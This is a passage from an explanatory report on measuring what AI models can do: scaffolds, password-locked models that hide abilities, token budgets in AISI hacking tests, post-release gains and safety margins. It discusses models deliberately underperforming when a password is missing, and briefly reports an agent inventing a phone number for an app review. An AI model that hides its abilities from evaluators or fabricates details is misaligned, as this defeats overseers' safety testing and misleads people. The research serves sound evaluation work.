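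The base version of GPT-4, before any post-training, succeeded on 5% of the tasks with a simple scaffold and an example of how an agent behaves. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30% with the same scaffold. This gain was about as large as the one from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

METR then improved the scaffold in stages. It changed the message format, added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images, and finally had the model propose eight actions at every step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among the eight. Together, these changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

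METR took this as tentative evidence that once a company has competently trained a model to act as an agent, others can't easily make it dramatically more capable. That was encouraging, because it suggested that outsiders would find only modest gains after release. But each of the two scores had a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true gain might have been zero or, very roughly, twice what METR measured.

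The experiment could have exaggerated the gains. METR picked some groups of tasks partly because a GPT-4 Turbo agent could do at least one of them, which tends to spread out the scores of agents near that level. It also spent only a day or two trying to get better results from the base model. A better effort would have made OpenAI's contribution look smaller.

But there are stronger reasons to think that METR's study missed some of the remaining gap. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service, and it left many obvious techniques untried. Its tasks weren't especially dangerous, and OpenAI may have done less to optimise the model for dangerous tasks. METR expected "substantial headroom to remain". An average over 195 mixed tasks could also have missed a large jump on one kind of task, such as GPT-4 Turbo's jump on memory flaws with a new scaffold. The result is best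 read as a record of what happened with GPT-4, not as a general limit on what better elicitation can add.

### Models with a known hidden ability

Greenblatt and colleagues tested how well elicitation works by deliberately hiding a model's ability. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Its score with the password showed what it could do. They then tried to recover that score without using the password.

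Fine-tuning on good examples worked well. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because the model learns much less from a single letter than from a full solution. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

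The quality of the examples mattered more than the quantity. When the researchers used answers from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but often remained far below its real ability, however many examples they added. On a task of explaining mistakes in code, even good reference answers didn't recover the locked model's full ability.

The researchers also tried training without good examples, using only a check on whether each answer was correct. In one method, the model wrote 640 answers, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability on the two coding tasks. It worked much less well on mathematics, where the weak model being imitated was so bad that the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to learn from. This kind of training failed when a model had been locked to produce random text, because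 there were no good answers to reward.

*The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), used a tougher lock that disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is missing. Prompting could still recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but steering, which adds a signal to the model's internal activity as it runs, could not. For writing code, only fine-tuning recovered the ability. Prompting alone may therefore reveal an ability on one kind of task and miss it on another.

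These results support making fine-tuning a standard part of testing, but drawing out the locked models' abilities is easier than the real problem. Greenblatt and colleagues had deliberately trained the strong behaviour into the model, so it may have been unusually easy to bring back. When they trained small models from scratch with the lock already in place, unlocking took two to four times as much data. They also didn't measure how much tools and scaffolds would add. And a model that deliberately underperformed might hide its abilities in ways that none of these locks imitate.

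*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 paper whose first author is Elizabeth Donoway, measured how much of the performance gap between pre-trained models and fully fine-tuned versions could be closed by training only a few parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. These are tiny fractions of a model's billions of parameters. The gap was defined by what full fine-tuning achieved, though, and a better method might have drawn out more.

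A large improvement after fine-tuning still leaves open whether the training revealed an ability or taught it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical before training. They propose measuring how much information the model absorbs on the way to its final score. If a model gives the correct answer a probability *p*, the answer costs −log₂ *p* bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. The excess description length is

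EDL = Σ (cost of each training answer when the model first sees it − average cost of a new answer after training)

Suppose two models train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, which gives a loss of 1 bit per answer, and both finish by giving the correct answer a probability of 95%, which gives a loss of about 0.07 bits. The first model reaches that level after two examples, so its loss above the final level adds up to about 2 bits. The second improves slowly and averages a loss of 0.5 bits per answer over the whole set, so its loss above the final level adds up to about 430 bits. Their final scores are the same, but the first model probably had the ability already and the second had to learn it.

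*Bits That Count* reports this pattern across several model families and kinds of task. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to bring out a large part of a model's maximum performance, while teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. This matters for misuse because an attacker with few resources can supply a handful of examples but may not be able to provide full training. The measure can mislead, since a model may also absorb some information early on just by learning the required answer format.

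### Average and best-case performance

Even with the elicitation fixed, testers have to decide whether to report how often a model succeeds or whether it can succeed at all. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 64% chance in 20. One report could correctly describe it as failing 95% of the time, and another as solving the task more often than not when given 20 attempts.

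Whether best-case or average performance is the better measure depends on the attacker. Someone looking for a flaw in software on their own computer can fail repeatedly and needs only one success, so best-case performance is the better measure. An intruder on a guarded network may set off an alarm at the first mistake, which makes the average more relevant. Using the best case also assumes that the attacker can tell which attempt worked.

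Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that the usual benchmarks are poorly suited to finding the most a model can do. Benchmarks need hundreds of cheap, automatic runs, while finding that limit may take one long, expensive attempt. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude agents built a C compiler for about $20,000. They also think testers should step in when an agent gets stuck on something irrelevant, such as a test meant to block bots.

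In their own trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It needed one avoidable piece of human help, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. The trial cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that went on writing the app, and most of the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The agent also invented a phone number for the review, which was visible in the log but would have been hidden by a simple pass mark.

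One success of this kind shows that a model can do something, but not that it can do it reliably. Human help can also make an agent look more independent than it was, so Kapoor and colleagues want testers to record every intervention. Where they can afford it, testers should also report success rates for a given number of attempts or amount of money. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* likewise treats the upper limit of a model's abilities as the target when testing for danger.

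Even if a model fails all ten of its attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. METR's protocol therefore tells testers who want to claim that a model is below a danger threshold to keep repeating the tasks until the whole confidence interval is below it, and to correct for having chosen when to stop. If they can't do this, they should treat the model as above the threshold.

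### What companies disclose

Companies usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities, its risks and the tests they ran. To judge how large the elicitation gap might be, a reader needs to know which checkpoint and scaffold the testers used, how many attempts they allowed, whether they fine-tuned the model on the dangerous task, and what they found in the failed transcripts.

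*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a 2025 review by a former OpenAI employee, found that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for specific dangerous tasks. OpenAI's public reports didn't make clear whether it was doing so. Someone who helped start this kind of safety testing in 2022 replied that he had warned then that it would be "worse than useless" without fine-tuning models for those tasks. That seems too strong when a model succeeds at the dangerous tasks it is tested on, but his complaint is convincing when a company uses a low score to argue that a model is safe.

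Safety frameworks tend to name elicitation methods without saying how much effort goes into them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies partly on whether they justified their elicitation effort by comparing it with what attackers might do. One framework scored 75% on this point after listing fine-tuning, teams of agents and prompt optimisation. The reviewers still wanted to know what resources it assumed attackers would have and how much computing power the company would use for fine-tuning.

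Details like these can change what a result means. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on examples written by an earlier version of Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues found evidence that examples from a weaker model can leave much of a stronger model's ability hidden, and used the disclosure to argue that the tests supported a weaker conclusion.

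## Deciding how much compute a test allows

The compute budget can change a result as much as the choice of fine-tuning examples. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), researchers gave an AI agent tasks in simulation software. When they limited each run to 115,000 tokens of output, 1 run in 48 succeeded, because the agent usually spent its whole budget before writing anything. When they doubled the limit, 32 runs in 62 succeeded, so the measured success rate jumped from 2% to 52% even though the model hadn't changed.

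Testers must decide how much compute to allow and whether to keep that amount the same from year to year. The most detailed evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced models. Its 2026 studies suggest that small compute budgets understate what recent models can do, and that a constant budget can make progress look slower than it is.

### Scores as curves

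A capability curve plots a model's score against the compute it may spend. To draw one, testers run every attempt up to a high limit and note how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. The score at a budget of *b* tokens is then

*S*(*b*) = (attempts that succeeded within *b* tokens) ÷ (all attempts)

In ten attempts at a hacking task, a model might succeed twice within 1 million tokens, three more times within 10 million, and once more at 40 million. Its score would be 20% with a limit of 1 million tokens, 50% with 10 million and 60% with 50 million. A tester who stopped each attempt at 1 million tokens would report eight failures, even though four of those attempts would have succeeded with more tokens.

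Under this scoring method, more compute can't undo a success, so each point on the curve is a lower bound on the points to its right. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the model would probably have scored higher with a larger budget. A run that hits the limit shows only that the model needed more compute than the limit allowed, if it could have succeeded at all. Statisticians call such a result censored. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) describes a method that continues some of the unfinished runs to estimate how much compute the rest would have needed.

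The curve never falls, partly because testers credit the model with its best answer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) also tried counting only the first or last answer in runs where the model got no feedback. Scores dropped on most of their benchmarks, especially on medical questions, where models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one. As with repeated attempts, people benefit from the best answer only if they can recognise it.

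### What happened when AISI raised the limits

Before late 2025, extra compute rarely made much difference in hacking tests, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, then ran some of their private tasks with much higher limits. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both let the model condense its earlier work so it could continue after filling its context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

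According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), recent models benefited from 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models also improved with more compute, but by less.

The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If the pattern continued, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that would take another 100 million.

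AISI warned that its samples were too small to give precise success rates and that its results on hacking might not apply elsewhere. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested whether they did, using five other benchmarks. They ran three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with the same simple scaffold and up to 100 tasks per benchmark. Each model made ten runs at each task, and learned whether each answer was right in only half of those runs. The paper also includes earlier AISI results on two hacking tests, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks.

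The gains from exceeding the usual published budget varied widely. Where the usual budget is a range, the table gives its upper end.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Software | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
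| Humanity's Last Exam | Academic questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 tasks and varied greatly between models. The 1.3-point gain on TerminalBench is also misleadingly small, because its budget rose by only about a third. That gain is equivalent to about 9 points for a tenfold increase. On SWE-Bench Pro, the budget nearly doubled and the gain was still tiny, so that curve does seem close to flat.

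AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports larger numbers because it starts from a smaller budget for software. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on the software benchmarks and about 22% on mathematics and academic tasks, though Humanity's Last Exam stopped at 5 million. The 22% is probably a relative increase rather than a number of points, because models gained an average of only 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam over the whole range from 64,000 to 5 million tokens.

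McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if the gain over its final doubling of compute is equivalent to less than 1 point per tenfold increase. A gain of 0.2 points over the last doubling counts as flat, since it is equivalent to 0.7 points per tenfold increase. A gain of 1 point is equivalent to 3.3, so the curve is still rising. By this standard, all six models tested on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million tokens, as were all ten tested on AISI's main hacking suite at 50 million.

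On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. A model answering a medical question can't check its answer this way. But the plateau applied only to using more tokens in a single run. When McFadyen and colleagues split the largest token budget across ten attempts and counted only the best one, the share of answers above a middling mark rose from 50% to 78%. A flat curve therefore shows the limit of one way of using compute, and another way may get more from the model.

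Some plateaus probably do reflect a lack of ability. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Mythos 5 could break encryption schemes, first with two hours per task and then with sixteen. In the first tier of tasks, its successes rose from 42 to 47 out of 49. The extra time let it build and run attacks it could already devise, but didn't give it new skill in cryptanalysis. It failed 386 tasks at both limits, many of them because no feasible amount of computing would have been enough.

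### Why small budgets cut off the longest tasks

AISI compared how long tasks take a skilled person with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve them. It used 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. The relation was roughly a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^α, with α between about 0.7 and 1.0

If α is 1, a task that takes a person eight times as long needs eight times as many tokens. If α is 0.7, it needs about four times as many. Suppose a one-hour task needs 1 million tokens. A limit of 2.5 million would allow tasks of up to 2.5 hours if α is 1, and 3.7 hours if α is 0.7. The model would fail every longer task, however capable it was, while the limit would not constrain short tasks.

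AISI also suggests thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These are only loose guides, since with an α of 1 or less, going from a minute to an hour would multiply the tokens by at most 60, not by the 1,000 these figures imply.

One of AISI's harder tests simulates an attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. GPT-5.5 had a limit of 2.5 million tokens on each of six other hacking tasks that take experts more than eight hours. It solved five of them every time, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that it also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

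GPT-5.5's success on the other five shows that the relation isn't fixed, since newer models can sometimes do a long task with relatively few tokens. AISI expects that the minimum may change as models improve. Token use also varies a lot between individual tasks. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) examined 500 software repairs and found that expert ratings of difficulty predicted token use only weakly. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

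The two findings are compatible. AISI measured the least compute used in any successful run of each task, and its tasks ranged from very short to many hours long. The software study measured the compute agents typically used, including wasted effort, on tasks of more similar length. How long a task takes a human can be a poor guide to the compute needed for one repair and still show roughly which tasks in a varied test suite a small budget will cut off.

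Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why AI systems now use more compute. They do work that would take a person longer, and they may also spend more relative to what a person would cost for the same work. A single token limit for every task is generous for a ten-minute task, compared with the cost of a person, and very low for a ten-hour one. Testers could avoid this by setting higher limits for tasks that would take a person longer.

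### How a constant budget can hide faster progress

AISI had been limiting models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its main measure of hacking ability. It explained in May that a constant limit kept results comparable over time. It also needed the limit to calculate time horizons. AISI measures horizons at 80% success, so it needs some tasks on which models succeed less often than that, and without the limit the best models succeeded too often. AISI acknowledged that the limit and its simple scaffold understated what models could do.

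In February 2026, AISI used this budget to estimate that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In July it compared budgets for models released over the previous year and found that the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. For the most capable models, the larger budget raised the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14.

The trend becomes steeper if newer models gain proportionally more from extra compute. Consider two invented models released a year apart:

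| | Older model | Newer model | Doublings in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon with a small budget | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 2 |
| Horizon with a large budget | 1 hour | 8 hours | 3 |

The large budget doubles the older model's horizon but quadruples the newer one's. A tester who always used the small budget would miss a third of the doublings in horizon between the two models, because the elicitation gap grew even though the elicitation method stayed the same. If both models had gained by the same factor, the small budget would have understated their horizons but given the right rate of growth.

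AISI's 60% figure shows that the small budget understated the rate of progress over that year. It doesn't show by itself that progress was speeding up, since the trend at the larger budget could have been steep but steady. In the March study, AISI found that large budgets had started to matter much more with models from November 2025 onwards, which is some reason to think the trend wasn't steady. If so, the two trends would have been fairly close before then and moved apart afterwards, and a chart based only on the small budget would have hidden an acceleration.

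The 60% does not apply to the earlier doubling time of 4.7 months. That estimate covers a longer period and a different set of models, so dividing it by 1.6 would combine two separate fits.

There are also reasons to treat the 60% as approximate, though the direction of the result seems more secure. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, so a horizon of 14 hours is an extrapolation, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. In May AISI said it was impossible to calculate horizons without the limit. In July it calculated them at 50 million tokens using a penalised fit, a statistical method that avoids extreme estimates when data are scarce.

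AISI said in July that more work was coming, including a paper that breaks capability curves into their parts and an analysis of human time and tokens. As of 25 November 2026, AISI had announced neither in its list of posts. McFadyen and colleagues published their study in June, so outsiders can examine their comparison across benchmarks in detail, but they have only AISI's summary of the power law.

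McFadyen and colleagues offer an explanation for why newer models benefit more from large budgets. They divided progress into three parts: reach (the share of tasks a model solved in at least two runs), reliability (the share of runs that succeeded on those tasks), and efficiency (the number of tokens it needed). Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis and were more reliable on all but HealthBench, but they used fewer tokens on only four.

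Newer models can solve tasks that older ones couldn't solve at any tested budget, and some of those solutions take many tokens, so a test with a small budget can miss them. If models had only become more efficient, a small budget would eventually be enough to show everything an older model could do with a large one. AISI says newer models also do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

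Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, is more sceptical that models are getting better at using compute. During a fellowship at MIRI, he analysed published benchmark results, including some for science and mathematics questions. He found diminishing returns in every period and no consistent change over time in how much models gained from each extra token. But the budget at which scores peaked generally grew, which by itself would make a fixed limit increasingly restrictive.

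Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens on AISI's hacking tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench. They found almost no such trend on Humanity's Last Exam, which Ruiloba Portilla also studied. A constant budget is therefore most likely to hide acceleration on tasks where an agent takes many steps with tools, such as hacking.

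### Fixed budget, plateau or full curve

In a July 2026 review of ways to measure an agent's ability, METR starts from two curves, which show the agent's score and a human's score at each amount of money, time or tokens used. The main measures use different parts of these curves.

| Measure | What it records | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed expenditure | The score with one set budget | Scores are still rising at that budget |
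| Score at practical plateau | The score once more spending adds little | The curve never flattens |
| Expenditure at fixed score | The spending needed to reach a target | The model can't reach the target |
| Returns to expenditure | How much the score rises as spending rises | The relation has no regular shape |
| Expenditure horizon | The highest spending at which the agent at least matches a human with the same budget | The agent wins at every level |

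Most published tests use a fixed budget. This keeps compute use low and makes results easy to compare, but it can put models in the wrong order. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports on a small Qwen model trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens per answer. When tested at that limit, it beat the original model by 34.8 percentage points. At 64,000 tokens it lost by 30.2 points, because it had learned to give short answers and made little use of the extra tokens.

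Testing a model with enough compute for its score to plateau comes closer to measuring the most it can do. But AISI's hacking curves were still rising at the highest budget, so there was no plateau to report. The compute needed to reach a plateau may also rise with each generation of models, in which case a chart of plateau scores would reflect both better models and larger budgets. That may be the right chart for someone who wants to know the present danger, but it should also show how much compute each score took.

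AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by checking whether a model's reach has stopped rising. If reach is still rising when the budget runs out, a low score could mean that the model is weak or that the test was too short. If it has stopped rising, weakness becomes a more likely explanation. Testers would need to find this budget again for each generation of models and type of task, because a budget that was enough for one model may be too small for the next.

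A full curve of scores at different budgets gives both the comparison and the higher score. Testers can run every model to 50 million tokens and report its score both there and at 2.5 million. McFadyen and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison, with matched budgets over a wide, shared range. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) did something similar with security agents by applying lower budgets to runs that had already finished. More money helped unevenly on a set of hacking tasks and did little on a test of defensive work.

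METR points out that this shortcut assumes the agent would have worked the same way under a tighter limit. A person who has a day for a task will plan differently from someone who has a week, and an agent that knows its budget may do the same. METR doesn't know how large the effect is. The researchers who worked on simulation software checked this on a small scale by telling the agent that its limit was 115,000 tokens when it was really 230,000. The agent succeeded in all four runs, which suggests the real limit mattered more than the stated one, but four runs are too few to settle this.

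Testers also have to choose between one long attempt and several short ones. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, splitting the same total budget across ten attempts instead of one raised success on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, success rose only from 63% to 65%, and splitting started to help only near 10 million tokens, because each attempt needed a lot of compute to make progress. Newer models generally gained less from splitting. A test that always splits its budget the same way could therefore give a misleading picture of progress, even if the total budget never changes.

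### What a larger test costs

Irregular proposes choosing a budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. METR describes an equivalent measure for a single problem, cost-of-pass, which is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. Suppose testers make ten attempts at each budget. At $2 an attempt, one succeeds, so each success costs $20. At $5 an attempt, five succeed, and the cost per success falls to $10. At $20 an attempt, six succeed, and it rises to about $33, because most of the extra money goes on runs that fail anyway.

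AISI and Irregular found this fall and rise in their own data, and AISI suggests using the low point to avoid overspending. That is a sensible way to estimate what a criminal would find profitable, but it is less suitable for finding the most dangerous thing a model can do. In the example, the low point misses the sixth success, and a state that badly wanted it would pay $33. For a specific attacker, it is more useful to measure the spending needed to reach the danger threshold and compare that with what the attacker could afford.

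Giving a model a large compute budget in hacking tests may cost surprisingly little. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. An amateur could afford many such runs, so a score from runs capped at 2.5 million tokens may understate what even people with few resources can achieve. At the same average price, running each of the 71 tasks in AISI's main hacking suite five times would cost about $3,600 per model. Larger simulations and longer tasks cost more, and testers may need many repeats to get a precise result. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

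Another way to save money would be to predict the score at a high budget from cheaper runs. AISI is working on this but still lists it as an open question. Extending the early part of a curve can overestimate the score. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), four agent systems kept improving as their budgets rose from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but the gains shrank at the largest budgets. Cheap runs can also miss tasks that a model solves only after tens of millions of tokens, since those tasks look the same as impossible ones until then.

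Past results are hard to place on a curve because testers often didn't publish the limits they used. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including company reports and public leaderboards, that reported results on the benchmarks in their study. Of these, 42 gave no token budget, and many also left out the time limit or the number of attempts. Without the token budget, a reader who sees a newer model outscore an older one can't tell whether the older one couldn't do the tasks or just ran out of tokens.

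## Allowing for gains that arrive after release

Even a test with a generous budget covers only the methods and prices that exist when it is run. People keep working on a model after its release, and some get better results from it than its developer did. A company that relies on a low score therefore needs to estimate how large those later gains could be and have a way to notice them.

### Where later gains come from

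In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) define a non-model gain as an improvement that doesn't come from pre-training or standard post-training. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, so they are partly describing the limits of their own company's approach.

Inference gains, which come from using more computing power when a model runs, can let a small model catch up with a larger one. In one case Goemans and colleagues cite, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters matched OpenAI's o3-mini after researchers used a new method for applying extra compute. In another, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. This is a problem for a company that keeps its best model behind safeguards, because attackers may get similar results from a model with public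 weights.

Systems gains come from what people build around a model, including tools, scaffolds, teams of agents and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Most products built on AI models add little to what the models can do at their best, but a few add a lot. Building a good scaffold costs far less than training a leading model.

Asset gains come from combining a model with something its developer doesn't have, such as a government's classified weapons research, data on enhanced pathogens or store of undisclosed software flaws. Only a few actors hold such assets, which limits the danger, but the developer can't test for gains from material it isn't allowed to see.

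Goemans and colleagues also expect gains from robot bodies, from interactions among many AI systems, and from continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after release. Continual learning would complicate re-scoring because the model people used in June would differ from the one the developer tested in March.

They concede that base models may still be the main constraint. The best-known gains from systems used models at or near the frontier, so controlling those models still gives a developer a lot of influence. They reply that better systems let more people reach dangerous abilities, even if the most capable model still sets the upper limit. They want to keep the rules for models and add others. This seems reasonable, but it leaves open how much outsiders can add to a given model.

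### Two systems on ARC-AGI-2

Some of the best-documented gains are on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, and gets two guesses. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, verifies leading results on 120 unpublished puzzles.

| | Poetiq's system | Johan Land's system |
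|---|---|---|
| Main underlying model | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 (X-High setting) |
| Model's own score | 31% | 52.9% |
| Model's cost per puzzle | $0.81 | $1.90 |
| System's score | 54% | 72.9% |
| System's cost per puzzle | $30.57 | $38.99 |
| Announced or submitted | 20 November 2025 | 15 December 2025 |
| Official result | Early December 2025 | 3 February 2026 |

Poetiq, an AI company outside Google, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points at about 38 times the cost. It used what ARC Prize (2025) calls a refinement loop, in which the system produces candidate solutions, checks them, and uses the feedback to improve them. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's high-compute version, scored 45% at $77.16 per puzzle. Poetiq beat that score, Google's best with Gemini 3, for less than half the price.

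*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that Land, an independent researcher, built. It collects up to 29 candidate answers, some from text, some from pictures of the grids and some from programs the models write. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read the reasoning behind all the candidates and choose the final guesses. On one public puzzle, 20 candidates were one of two wrong answers and only one candidate was right, but the GPT-5.2 judges included it among the final guesses.

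The comparison with GPT-5.2 alone is imperfect because Land also used models from Google and Anthropic. A company that tests only its own models would miss a gain of this kind. But the official run may have understated what the system could do. OpenAI's privacy settings switched off some of the tools the system normally used, and Land thinks failed requests inflated the cost. He measured a score of 76.1% at $19.69 per puzzle on the public set.

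Land's system still had some ability left to draw out. In its public run, at least one candidate was correct on 86% of the 167 test grids, but the system got only 77% right. Better judging of the same candidates could have added about 9 points.

Base models were improving quickly too. GPT-5.2 by itself scored almost as high as Poetiq's first system at about a sixteenth of the cost. Land was using GPT-5.2 less than a month after Poetiq's announcement. He expects the advantage of systems like his to shrink as models improve. ARC Prize expects AI companies to build refinement loops into their own products.

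The advantage hadn't shrunk much by then, though. Poetiq's system solved the equivalent of a third of the puzzles that Gemini 3 Pro had failed, and Land's solved over two-fifths of those that GPT-5.2 had failed. Two systems are too few to show a trend, but they suggest that a scaffold can help a strong model as well as a weaker one.

It is less clear how far these gains would extend to other tasks. ARC Prize says the refinement systems it has seen are specific to one domain. It also suspects that the models were trained on a lot of ARC data, because Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour code without being given it. A refinement loop needs a quick way to check answers, so similar systems seem more likely to raise scores in hacking than in biology, where checking is harder.

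### Gains on dangerous tasks

Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger. According to Goemans and colleagues, it was the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers. They also cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Claude Code in autumn 2025. These examples show that both developers and attackers build systems for finding or exploiting flaws, but Goemans and colleagues give no score for the models alone, so we can't tell how much the systems added.

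Riegler and colleagues did make that comparison with their small open-weight model, and most of the gain came from conventional software. They didn't fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning is another source of gains for anyone who has a model's weights, and Greenblatt and colleagues' results with password-locked models suggest that it may take very few examples when the model already has the ability.

### Compute-equivalent gain

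A 23-point gain on puzzles can't be compared directly with a 23-point gain on hacking tasks. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for post-training enhancements. They asked how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. The compute-equivalent gain is

CEG = *C*′ ÷ *C*

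where *C* is the compute used to train the model, and *C*′ is the compute needed to train a model that gets the enhanced score without the enhancement. If a scaffold lifts a model's score from 40% to 55%, and an unaided model would need five times the training compute to reach 55%, the scaffold's CEG is 5.

Their estimate for chain-of-thought prompting used two of Google's PaLM models, one with 62 billion parameters and one with 540 billion. Google trained both on the same 780 billion tokens, so the compute was roughly proportional to the number of parameters, and the larger model used about 9 times as much (540 ÷ 62). On school mathematics problems, chain-of-thought prompting improved the smaller model's score by more than switching to the larger model did, so the CEG was about 9.

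Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is probably too high. The larger PaLM model had too little training data for its size, so a better-trained model with the same compute would have been harder to match. They found much smaller gains when they repeated the estimate with newer models.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Epoch AI's summary of the study, reports that some enhancements improved models as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have, at less than 1% of the cost of training. It later gives a typical range of 5 to 30 times. These ranges describe models from 2023 and earlier. METR's 2024 experiment with GPT-4 found only a small and uncertain gain from outside improvements, so the older ranges aren't a safe prediction for a model that its developer has already trained well as an agent.

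To use a CEG in a safety margin, a developer has to turn it back into points. If a score rises by *b* points each time training compute doubles, the enhancement adds

gain in points = *b* × log₂(CEG)

If *b* is 4, a CEG of 5 adds about 9 points and a CEG of 20 adds about 17. The formula assumes that scores rise steadily with compute, which isn't true near 0% and 100%.

Two enhancements, each with a CEG of 10, would add 13 points apiece if used alone. If their effects multiplied, together they would have a CEG of 100 and add 27 points. But if both corrected the same mistakes, the second might add nothing. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish, but they had too little data to estimate how fast.

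Gains may also fail to carry over to dangerous tasks. Toolformer, a model trained to use several tools, had a CEG above 20 on factual and mathematical questions but barely improved at translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. Researchers tend to publish results on benchmarks where their method works well. And for some tasks a CEG is meaningless, because a model without tools can't do them however much compute went into its training.

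Very large compute-equivalent gains (CEGs) deserve particular suspicion, because they may simply mean that extra training compute does little for the task. Goemans and colleagues cite the 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues for the claim that specialised data can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute, and they use it to suggest that asset gains could be significant. But Davidson and colleagues thought some of their own highest estimates were implausible.

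### How to set a margin

A safety margin, or safety buffer, is the distance between the score at which a model would be dangerous and the lower score at which the developer acts. Anthropic built one into the pass mark in its 2023 policy. Davidson and colleagues report that the company counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks.

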